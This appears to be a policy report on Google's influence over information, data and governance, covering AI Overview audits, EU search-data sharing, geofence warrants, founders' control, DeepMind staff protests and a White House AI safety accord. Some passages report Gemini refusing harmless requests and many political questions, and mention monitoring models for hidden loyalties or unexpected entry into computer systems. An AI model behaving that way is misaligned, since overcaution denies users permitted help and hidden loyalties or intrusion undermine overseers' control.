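Xu and colleagues broke the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to check each claim against the pages its overview cited. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. For the remaining 7%, the researchers found nothing on the cited pages that addressed the claim. Two people checked a sample of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98 out of 100.

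The true error rate may be lower, since the researchers could not check the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5%. Political overviews did better than average, and sources supported 94% of their claims.

The overviews also cited reasonably credible sources. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites they cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page. That gap partly reflects the many links to social media and video sites lower on the page. The first three links, which people are most likely to open, were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources.

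Google's assistant did worse in an earlier test of news questions. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of all answers and in 76% of Gemini's, mostly because of poor sourcing. Google has since replaced the Gemini models tested, so the figure is a poor guide to Gemini in late 2026.

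None of this measures political slant directly. An overview can repeat its sources faithfully and still mention only the cost of a school measure. The summary without the expiry date would get a perfect score in Xu's audit, because the cited pages would support every claim in it.

Auditors can test for omissions when experts agree on what an answer should contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical overviews, graded them against criteria written by physicians. It cites an earlier study in which most overviews on baby care and pregnancy left out basic safety advice. The two sides of a referendum would find it much harder to agree on such criteria, but an election office could at least publish the basic facts of each measure and check whether Google's summaries include them.

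The closest evidence on slant concerns other products. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news summaries by three AI browsers with the original articles. On average, the articles fully supported 83% of the sentences in a summary, and the summaries were less politically biased than the articles. Many readers would welcome less bias, but the software still changed the political tone of what journalists had written, and a company with that ability could also make summaries more biased.

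### What Google has chosen to do

Google has openly limited what its AI tells people about elections. In December 2023 it announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, and by March 2024 it was applying the limits worldwide. When asked about a candidate, Gemini would say it was still learning how to answer and suggest a Google search. In August 2024, before the American presidential election, Google also restricted AI Overviews on some election topics. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini still declined many political questions, although its main competitors had become more willing to answer them.

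Google said it limited Gemini's answers about elections out of caution, and refusing to answer is safer than giving a voter the wrong polling date. No one has shown that the limits favored any candidate. They also made Gemini less useful to voters, which a company seeking political influence would be unlikely to want.

Gemini's image generator showed in February 2024 how a hidden choice can affect what people see. Users asked for pictures of historical figures, and the results included Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within days. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the executive in charge of Search, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused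 some harmless requests.

Google had deliberately influenced how its AI portrayed people, without telling users, for a social purpose that many, but not all, of them shared. The absurd results were accidental. Nothing in the episode shows that Google tried to help a party or candidate, though critics on the American right saw the episode as proof of the company's politics.

That July, Google's autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search as people type, was not suggesting searches about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump days after it happened. Google said the cause was an outdated protection against suggestions about political violence. That explanation is plausible, but the public could not verify it.

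Google has used its search page for a political purpose at least once, to campaign against Australia's news law, and has withdrawn news links in disputes over similar laws. It did both openly, to defend its own business. There is no public evidence that Google has secretly slanted its AI answers to favour a candidate, a party or a side in a referendum.

### Who would notice a small change

Outsiders do not have a good chance of finding such evidence, so its absence is only partly reassuring. Users did expose the image problem, because anyone could see that a picture of a German soldier was wrong. A crude attempt to use Gemini for political campaigning would probably be detectable too. In the British experiments, the most persuasive models and instructions also produced more false statements, which fact-checkers can count. Nearly 30% of their claims were false, compared with 16% on average.

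A small change in emphasis would be much harder to spot. Xu and colleagues, who did the largest recent audit, collected only 162 political overviews in 40 days. If Google had altered one political overview in every hundred, their sample would have had about a one-in-five chance of including no altered overviews. Even if it had included one, a single odd summary would look like a mistake.

Suppose instead that half of all summaries of a measure normally start with its cost, and that Google raised this to 55% for one group of voters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference for that one measure by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,560 summaries from that group and as many from another, nearly 20 times the number of political overviews in the audit.

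To detect a change in search results, researchers would also have to search under the same conditions as the users it affects. Xu and colleagues searched from data centres in Virginia and used a fresh browser profile each time, with no history and no account. This keeps past activity from skewing the measurements, but it would miss any change aimed at signed-in users, people with a particular search history or voters in Ohio.

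Recording what real people see, as Agarwal and Sen did, would avoid that problem. But the United States has 435 congressional districts, so a panel of 1,065 people would have only two or three members in each. A campaign could recruit far more volunteers in one district and has a strong incentive to check what they see. But it would also benefit from claiming unfair treatment, so few people outside its party would believe it without independent confirmation.

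Normal variation in Google's products makes the task even harder. The company often changes its models and tests new designs on some of its users, and the same question asked twice in a row can produce differently worded answers. A researcher who found that two groups of voters got different summaries would still have to rule out a routine test, a new model or a change in the news as the cause.

Xu and colleagues want Google to give auditors an interface for running such tests at scale, or to share data with independent researchers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can already request internal data from very large search engines to study risks to elections, among other things. A record of which summaries Google showed to which groups of users would reveal differences between groups that no outside crawler could find, but not whether anyone had intended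 them.

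## What joining the data adds

Google keeps records of what people do with the summaries it shows them. For someone with a personal account, it may also hold years of searches, emails, photographs and YouTube viewing. Google can use this data to improve a product for everyone, to tailor an answer to one person, or to learn something about that person. Each use depends on different records, though both critics and defenders tend to treat all the data as one advantage.

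### Improving, tailoring and finding out

Google needs a huge number of queries and clicks to improve search, but it hardly matters whose they are. If thousands of people immediately leave the first result and stay on the second, the second should probably rank higher. DuckDuckGo told the US appeals court that it runs its search engine without tracking users' sessions or building profiles from their clicks. Language models also learn from web pages, videos and conversations with users, and one person's mail would add almost nothing to that data.

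For tailoring, the reverse is true. Gemini can find out when someone's flight leaves from one booking confirmation but not from a million strangers' clicks, so mail, documents, photographs, location and the contents of the screen matter most.

Google, or a police officer with a warrant, can use the same records to learn things that a person never told anyone. Location and searches are especially revealing. The place where a phone is kept every night is usually its owner's home, and people ask Google about illnesses and debts they would hide from friends.

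Google's policies differ by type of account.

| Account | Improving products and models | Tailoring answers | Learning about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Google uses searches and clicks, and Gemini conversations unless the user turns this off. It says it does not train Gemini directly on Gmail inboxes or Photos libraries. | Gemini can use mail, photos and activity if the user connects them. | Google chooses advertisements using searches and YouTube activity, but not the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos. |
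| Workspace, through an employer or school | Google promises not to train its general models on customers' content without permission. | Gemini can use files the employee may open, if the administrator allows it. | The employer can inspect its employees' accounts. |
| Google Cloud | The terms forbid training on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction. | The customer decides what its own software does. | The customer decides how to analyse the records it stores. |

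Google is technically able to break these promises. A large Cloud customer can enforce its contract in court and take its business to Amazon. People with free accounts have much less bargaining power, and Google can rewrite their terms within the limits of privacy law.

### Gemini across Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search

In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history together. Google first offered it to paying American subscribers with personal accounts. The feature is off by default, and users choose which services to connect. Google said Gemini would try to show where it had found a personal detail and would avoid making assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health unless the user raised them. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to get consent before it combines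 personal data from its main services.

Maria, an invented example, teaches history in Florida, where public employees may not strike. Her Gmail contains a receipt for 40 red T-shirts, she has searched for the penalties for striking teachers, and her Photos library has a picture of a whiteboard listing six schools. The T-shirts could be for a sports day, the search for a lesson, and the whiteboard from a training course. Together, the three records suggest that she is helping to organise a strike.

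Suppose that one in 100 local teachers is an organiser, and that each clue is five times as likely to appear in an organiser's account as in another teacher's. One clue raises the probability that Maria is an organiser from 1% to about 5%. Two clues raise it to 20%, and all three to 56%. This calculation treats the clues as independent, but they are not entirely so, since a teacher who merely supports a strike might leave all three. The real probability would therefore be lower, but combining the clues would still raise it much more than any one service could.

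Such inferences can also be wrong. Google warned that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when they actually go there for their son.

Maria can consent for herself, but not for the colleague who emailed her about the plan. The feature as Google launched it does not cover her school mailbox, though her employer can read her mail there. If her union keeps its membership list on Google Cloud, the list may be stored in the same data centre as her photographs, separated only by Google's terms and internal controls.

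There is no public evidence that Google has searched personal accounts for political organisers. There is fairly weak evidence that it could use the same knowledge to change Maria's mind, since personal tailoring added very little in the British persuasion experiments. Joining the data seems to help much more with identifying people than with persuading them.

### How much search records improve search

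Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, describes typing "grand prix", clicking on nothing, and then typing "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He left a chess.com page after 1.5 seconds but stayed on a Reddit page for 37.8 seconds. Google could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess rather than motor racing, and that the Reddit page was probably more useful.

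Rivals need Google's records for rare and ambiguous searches, which they may never have received before, but not for ones like "capital of Switzerland". Even for Google, about 15% of each day's searches are new. According to PPC Land, the court in the American search case found that people entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Judge Mehta also cited a comparison of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google and Bing, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

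These figures measure the gap in data, which may be larger than the gap in quality. Google argued at trial that additional data brings diminishing returns. That is surely true of common searches, where another click adds little to the millions already recorded, but the argument is less convincing for rare searches, where even Google has few examples. Google's choice to train part of its ranking system on 13 months of records also suggests it finds the older ones useful.

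Better search results might still not win a rival many users, just as worse results did not clearly drive people away from Bing in the experiment by Allcott and his colleagues. Shared data would probably most help companies that already have an audience but need better search, such as AI chatbot companies.

The European Commission believes that Google's search records give its chatbots an advantage. According to PPC Land, the Commission's decision describes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant as innovative but says that Google's chatbots are better at finding material on the web. In 2025 Mehta had found no distinct technical advantage in Google's models. Both could be right, because a rival model might answer as well as Gemini when given the same pages but find worse pages when it searches. Researchers could test this by giving several models identical pages and then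 letting each use its own search system.

### What Google must share in Europe

Google has offered search data to European rivals since March 2024, but it released a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) estimated that this rule removed more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of total query volume. The remaining 58% of volume came from less than 1% of distinct queries, which are the common searches that rivals handle best. Google estimated that the rule removed 30% to 40% of the volume. Only one company licensed the data, and it acquired only a small sample.

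The Commission's specification decision of 16 July 2026 replaced most of these terms.

| Term | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they search the web |
| Clicks | Totals for each result or block of results | Order and duration of clicks, returns to the results page, scrolling and more |
| Position of results | Average over three months | Position on each page shown |
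| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, with daily batches |
| Price | About €1.6–9.9 million for a full quarterly dataset | Google's added costs plus a capped return, with a further margin in exceptional cases |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |

An applicant needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google may reject companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data-protection risk.

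Google argued that chatbots were virtual assistants, not search engines. The European Commission answered that the part of a chatbot that finds web pages crawls, indexes and ranks them as any search engine does. A chatbot company may use the data to improve that part, but the Commission forbids using it to train general-purpose models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results.

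The order covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, though Google has to share only the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission also considers Gemini an entry point to Google Search but postponed the terms for sharing Gemini's data. Rivals will therefore learn little from the longer conversations that are replacing some searches.

### How the data become anonymous

Suppose someone in Ghent searches on a phone for "eczema cream" and then adds the word "pregnancy". Google first removes the account name, internet address and exact time, and separates the queries from everything else this person has searched for. Desfontaines considers this separation the most important protection, because a person is much easier to identify from a whole search history than from a single query.

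Google then deletes any record containing a word, name, address or telephone number that fewer than 50 people have searched for in about a year. A search for "eczema cream pregnancy" would pass this test, but adding a doctor's unusual surname would probably get it deleted. Under the earlier method, the original search would have survived only if 30 people had typed those exact words. Google also deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language, which may include text that someone pasted by accident.

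Next, Google replaces the location with a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants, and the phone's model with "mobile". If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, kind of device and language, Google gives only the country, and it deletes the record if the group is still too small. The Commission says 95% of users fall into groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives 25,000.

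Finally, Google may reconnect up to three successive queries if each refines the one before. A rival could then see that a search for eczema cream led to one about pregnancy, but not that the same person later looked for a divorce lawyer.

The law protects only the person who searched. If that person typed a politician's name, the name can stay in the data, and European privacy law still applies to it.

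### Google's privacy objection

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the order would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without users' knowledge or consent, according to PPC Land. Google's strongest evidence came from its scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii, who told the Commission that a Google team had needed less than two hours to identify people in data treated with the draft method. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* called the figure plausible given the technical literature.

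A representative of the search engine Brave shared the concern, telling TechRadar that the draft data were not provably anonymous and that nobody should share them in that form. Brave competes with Google, so its support is more persuasive than that of a company that depends on Google. Mehta had raised the same problem in the United States. LAist reports that he gave the example of someone in a small town searching for a rare health condition.

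Desfontaines replies that Google tested the draft, ignored the contracts and audits, and used more resources than a recipient realistically would. He adds that Google mostly did not check whether its matches were correct. But some of Google's findings showed more risk than the Commission was willing to accept. The Commission then enlarged the regions and raised the minimum group size from 50 people to 1,000, so Google's objection improved the final method.

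The two sides also use different standards. Google's lawyers say anonymisation must make identification practically impossible before the data leave the company. The Commission allows a small remaining risk if an attacker cannot reliably find a chosen person's searches, put a name to a random record or identify many people by simple means. It also requires contracts to reduce that risk further. If an attacker could trace one record in a million, a file of a billion records might pass the Commission's test and still expose 1,000 searches.

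Recipients must keep the data separate from their other systems, may not try to identify anyone, and must delete it after 13 months. An independent auditor checks them before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year. The International Center for Law & Economics objected to the draft, arguing that the scheme works only if both the technical and the contractual protections hold. An audit can find poor security but may miss an employee who recognises a neighbour's search and tells no one.

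*Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo has asked who will check the cost and filter figures that Google supplies. If Google filters out too much, its rivals get worse data and may not know what is missing. Google therefore has a commercial reason to filter too strictly, while recipients may have one to want too little filtering.

Few of the participants are neutral. Desfontaines used to lead a Google team that advised on anonymisation, and the Commission paid him to help design the new method. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. In June, Google proposed 60 days of further development followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because it legally had only six months to decide, though it had commissioned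 its own expert tests.

*Google appeals against EU order to share data* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes Google's warning of "irreversible harm to user privacy". Google has also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order during the case, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). Unless the court agrees, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

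The order could narrow Google's lead in improving search, but it does little about Google's lead in tailoring answers to each user. No rival will receive data linking a person's searches to their mail or photographs, which the privacy rules are meant to prevent. Mehta's order to share some search data in the United States has the same limit. A rival assistant can match Gemini's tailoring only if users give it their own records.

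### Publishers' pages and creators' videos

Some of Google's most useful data is other people's work. On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of web publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI broke competition law. Opening an investigation does not establish a breach, and the law sets no deadline for finishing one.

The Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Search. Publishers can block Google from training Gemini on their pages through a setting called Google-Extended, but this does not keep their work out of AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of Search. They could also block Google's crawler altogether, but the Commission observes in its search-data decision that hardly any do, because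 they cannot accept disappearing from Google's index.

Creators who upload to YouTube must let Google use their videos, including to train AI, and Google does not pay them separately for this. YouTube's rules forbid other AI developers from taking the videos for training, although creators can choose to permit it. The Commission is examining whether these terms put rival developers at a disadvantage.

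Google said at its opening that the case risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market. That description may fit the chatbot market, but a newspaper negotiates with Google mainly as a source of readers. It could refuse an AI start-up without losing anything, but it could lose much of its audience if it refused Google. The claim about YouTube is harder to assess because nobody outside Google knows how much the site's videos have improved Gemini.

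### Demands from governments

The theory that states exploit private hubs applies most directly to data about individuals. Google publishes the number of government requests it receives for user data, and that number passed 200,000 in a six-month period in 2023. These totals are a poor measure of how many people are affected, because one request can cover a single mailbox or everyone who was near a certain building.

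Police obtained the broader kind of search through geofence warrants, which ask for the phones that were near a crime scene at a given time. Google counted 982 of these warrants in the United States in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Google was the obvious source because its Location History service could locate a phone to within about 20 metres, according to *Chatrie v United States*, a law firm's guide. Records from mobile phone masts have a margin of error of between an eighth of a mile and several miles.

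The case that reached the Supreme Court began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Police asked Google about phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied records for 19 users without their names. Police then obtained more location records for nine of them, and finally the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that acquiring Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by choosing to use Google's location history. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the decision extended a 2018 ruling on phone-mast records,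 even though police had asked for only a few hours of data.

Police now need a valid warrant for such data, but they already had a warrant in this case. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, notes that the Court left lower courts to decide whether that warrant was specific enough and based on sufficient grounds for suspicion. If those courts accept warrants that cover everyone near a building, police will have more paperwork but can continue the practice.

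Google had already done more than the Court to limit these searches. In December 2023 it announced that it would move Location History, now called Timeline, from its servers to users' phones, and it completed the change over the next two years. Users can keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google cannot read it. Police can still search a phone they have seized or ask another company for its location records, but Google no longer has a central store of Timeline data that it can search on their behalf.

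The change did not cover searches, which can also lead police to people they have never heard of. After arson killed five people in Denver in 2020, investigators asked Google who had looked up the house's address, and Google's answer led them to suspects. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. *Chatrie* concerned location, so American courts still have to decide how far its reasoning protects search records.

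Maria's mail, photographs and searches also remain on Google's servers. Investigators who suspected her of organising a strike could seek a warrant requiring Google to hand over all three. They would then have to work out how the T-shirts and the whiteboard were connected. If she had asked Gemini to help plan the next meeting and had left her conversation history on, Gemini's reply might already contain the explanation.

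## Who can direct these capacities or block their use

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, decide who runs the company because together they hold more than half of the shareholders' votes. Investigators with a warrant can make Google hand over a user's records, but they have no say in who runs it.

### What the founders' votes decide

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Class A and Class C shares trade on the stock market, while Alphabet's directors and executives hold 92% of Class B. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes on 6 April 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3%, or 52.7% together. They own only roughly a tenth of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*,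 a shareholder proposal to end the extra votes.

A proposal to give every share one vote won about 31% of the vote at the annual meeting on 5 June 2026. Excluding insiders' shares, support was an estimated 96%.

The founders' control depends on their voting together. If they disagreed and everyone else voted, Page would need almost half of the remaining votes to win, and Brin slightly more than half. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so on the April figures they could sell only about 70 million of their 748 million Class B shares before their joint vote fell below half.

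Shareholders elect all ten directors every year and can remove any of them without giving a reason. The directors appoint the chief executive. Page and Brin could therefore replace Pichai through the board, but shareholders do not vote on how Gemini describes a ballot measure or which assistants may read a phone's screen.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin's informal influence is harder to measure. Both sit on the board and are employees with a $1 annual salary, and Brin has worked with the Gemini team since 2023. A manager may well treat a suggestion from either of them as an order.

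### Who would have to carry out an order

An executive who wanted to use Google's products for a political purpose would need other people's help. The number of people needed, and whether any of them work outside Google, depends on the product.

| Change | Who at Google would probably have to act | Who outside Google could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| How AI Overviews describe a ballot measure | Engineers who train or instruct the model, and the staff who test it | Nobody before release |
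| Which assistant a phone's side button opens | Managers who negotiate with phone makers, and their lawyers | Samsung or another phone maker |
| Which assistants can act in other apps | Android engineers, security staff and lawyers | The European Commission, for phones in the EU |

Gemini's answers are the easiest of these for Google to change, because it needs no partner's agreement. When Google tuned its image generator to show a wider range of people, users learned of the change only from the absurd results.

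Staff who would refuse an openly political order might carry out the same order if it sounded routine. For example, a manager could tell a team to begin every summary of a tax measure with its cost to a household, on the grounds that readers want a concrete number. The rule would be defensible and consistent, but it would favour opponents of every tax measure. Engineers would leave a record of the change in Google's software, but a colleague who read it might see nothing wrong.

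Automation could reduce the number of people whose help an executive needs. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the same concern about armies. If AI systems write the code and run the tests, fewer employees will see a change before users do.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to legally separate their research from Google's management. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a research scientist who resigned this year, Google promised when the founders sold the company in 2014 that it would never use their AI for military purposes. The founders later sought a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused.

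In April 2021 Demis Hassabis told DeepMind staff that the negotiations with Google were over. Fudzilla reports that he said an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. An independent board might have been able to block uses of DeepMind's models that Google wanted, but executives on an internal board answer to the managers whose plans they review.

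Hassabis has since argued, according to Turner, that an independent board would probably fail in a real crisis, and that trust and taking part in decisions matter more. OpenAI's experience partly supports him. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. But that board had the formal power to act, which DeepMind never obtained. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that Hassabis's move out of daily management in August drew the laboratory further into Google, while Google said his role had expanded.

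### Staff protest and the AI principles

Google's employees have stopped a project. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition and several resigned over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire. It also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

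Later protests achieved much less. The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts* describes a letter that about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the division, signed in May 2024. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, has argued that Google needs to work with democratic governments. Turner reports that Hassabis later told staff the principles had not changed, and that Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google can approve almost anything case by case under that test, whereas the old pledges ruled out some uses in advance.

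In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, and that the number later reached about 1,000. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

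Turner had tried to get better terms. He reasoned that Google could ignore 100 ordinary engineers but not the few researchers it would struggle to replace, so he focused on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to intervene.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise on contracts. Google Cloud would have had two of its seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days. Management could have overruled the body, but would have had to tell AI staff when it did so in a yearly report. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Google signed the deal before anyone gave Turner an assessment.

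This account comes from one participant, who left in protest. But he includes evidence in Google's favour, such as its withdrawal from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. He also acknowledges that Dean, who left in August, has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon deal.

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff had lost influence because of layoffs and because Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they used to organise. Management could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms. Refusing had made Google look principled in 2018, but by 2026 it might have put the company at a disadvantage with an important customer.

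Individual resignations continued. TechRadar reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned over the agreement and accused management in a letter of losing its "moral compass".

DeepMind's British employees have sought a more permanent voice through a union. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% supported asking for recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The unions would represent about 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). Google declined voluntary recognition on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those talks could still lead to recognition, but the request Google declined covered bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, not over who may use Gemini.

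Petitions and resignations now seem unlikely to stop something that management openly wants, but leaks may be more effective against plans it wants to hide. Google did not announce the Pentagon agreement to its staff, yet the press reported it within days. An executive who ordered a secret slant in Gemini's answers would have to expect the same if somebody recognised the slant.

### What governments have made Google do

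Under the command view, governments can overrule Google's management when they care enough. Google's dealings with Donald Trump are a useful test of this, because he has both sued the company and led the government that regulates it.

YouTube suspended Trump's channel after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and he sued that July. YouTube restored the channel in 2023. On 29 September 2025, with Trump back in office, it agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle the suit, of which $22 million went towards a new White House ballroom. YouTube admitted no wrongdoing and did not have to change its products or rules.

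YouTube's payment to settle Trump's lawsuit equals about 25 minutes of Alphabet's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. YouTube had a good chance of winning, because a federal judge had dismissed Trump's similar case against Twitter in 2022. Companies often settle weak claims to save trouble, but the payment also looks like an attempt to stay on good terms with a president whose Justice Department was suing Google. If so, it achieved little, since the department appealed for a tougher remedy in the search case four months later.

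Google's removal of apps for reporting immigration agents is harder to interpret. In October 2025 Apple removed one called ICEBlock after the Justice Department demanded it. Google then removed similar apps, including Red Dot, from its Play store. Google said the department had not contacted it and ICEBlock had never been on Google Play. It said the apps broke its rules on content with a high risk of abuse, and that they shared the location of a vulnerable group that had recently faced violence linked to this kind of app. A gunman had fired on an immigration office in Dallas in September.

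If that account is accurate, Google acted before anyone ordered it to. Its managers may have considered the apps dangerous, or they may have expected a demand and wanted to avoid it. Google's navigation app Waze lets drivers report police cars, which is some evidence about its motive, though those reports mostly help other drivers avoid speeding fines. Android users could still install the removed apps from elsewhere, which iPhone users mostly could not. The outcome suited the administration whatever Google's motive, and when a company acts without a government order, a court has no order to review.

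In Russia, Google at first complied with government demands and later refused them. On 17 September 2021, the first day of a parliamentary election, Google and Apple removed an app in which allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended candidates. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, YouTube blocked Russian state-funded channels and refused to restore them despite mounting fines. Google moved most of its staff out of the country, and its Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy after the authorities seized its bank account. Russia later slowed YouTube until many people could barely use it.

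The Russian state could command Google while Google had employees within its reach. After they left, it could block the service but not control it. The United States has far more of Google within reach, including the company's headquarters, most of its senior staff and many of its data centres. But Google can challenge the government's demands in American courts. In 2006 it fought a Justice Department subpoena for search records, though other companies had complied with similar ones. A judge ordered Google to hand over 50,000 web addresses but none of its users' queries.

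Defence work makes the Pentagon and its AI suppliers depend on each other. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that the Pentagon's deals with AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in a single quarter. The Pentagon gets more leverage from what it can do to a company that refuses its terms than from this money. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told contractors to stop using its products. But the Pentagon also needs suppliers that will not withdraw. The New York Times reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and several of its researchers had supported Anthropic in court.

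Governments have obtained money, data and app removals from Google, sometimes without asking. No government got Google to rewrite its AI's answers in any of these cases, and there is no public evidence that the American government has tried.

### The White House accord

Google has also accepted some outside scrutiny of its models. On 29 September 2026, Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (IANS, *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, also joined. The commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

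The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some with the White House on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What Google has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
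| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The auditor is not required to finish by a particular date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

The White House wants the controls to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor with that task might discover that Gemini had broken into another company's network, and a thorough one might also look for a hidden loyalty to a person or faction. But the auditor would have no obvious reason to check whether Gemini's summaries of a ballot measure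 begin with its cost, which assistant opens when someone presses a button on a Samsung phone, or why Google refused a rival Android certification.

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy and operational risks, could carry out the board's review. All its members are independent directors, so they have no management jobs at Alphabet to lose if they question Pichai, but Page and Brin can vote them off the board.

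### How quickly outsiders can act, and what they can see

Unlike an auditor under the accord, courts and regulators can give Google binding orders. They can also demand documents that no user or customer would see. But they usually act slowly and after the fact.

| Outside check | Speed | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US courts | Almost five years from complaint to remedies in the search case | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Order changes |
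| European Commission, under competition law | Almost seven years from opening the Google Shopping case to a fine | Internal documents | Impose fines and order changes |
| European Commission, under the Digital Markets Act | Six months to decide on Android, and about 18 months before most features must open | Google's compliance reports and any data it demands | Spell out duties, then fine Google if it disobeys |
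| Britain's CMA | Nine months to place Google search under special supervision, with further steps for each duty | Information it demands from Google | Impose duties and fines |
| Auditor under the accord | Google must hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for results | Probably what Google agrees to show | Report problems |
| Business customers | Weeks to years, depending on their contracts | Their own use of Google's services | Take their money elsewhere |
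| Users | Minutes | Their own answers and settings | Leave |

The Shopping case concerned Google's preference for its own price-comparison service in search results. The European Commission opened the case in November 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024, almost 14 years after the case opened, and by then people had begun to ask chatbots what to buy.

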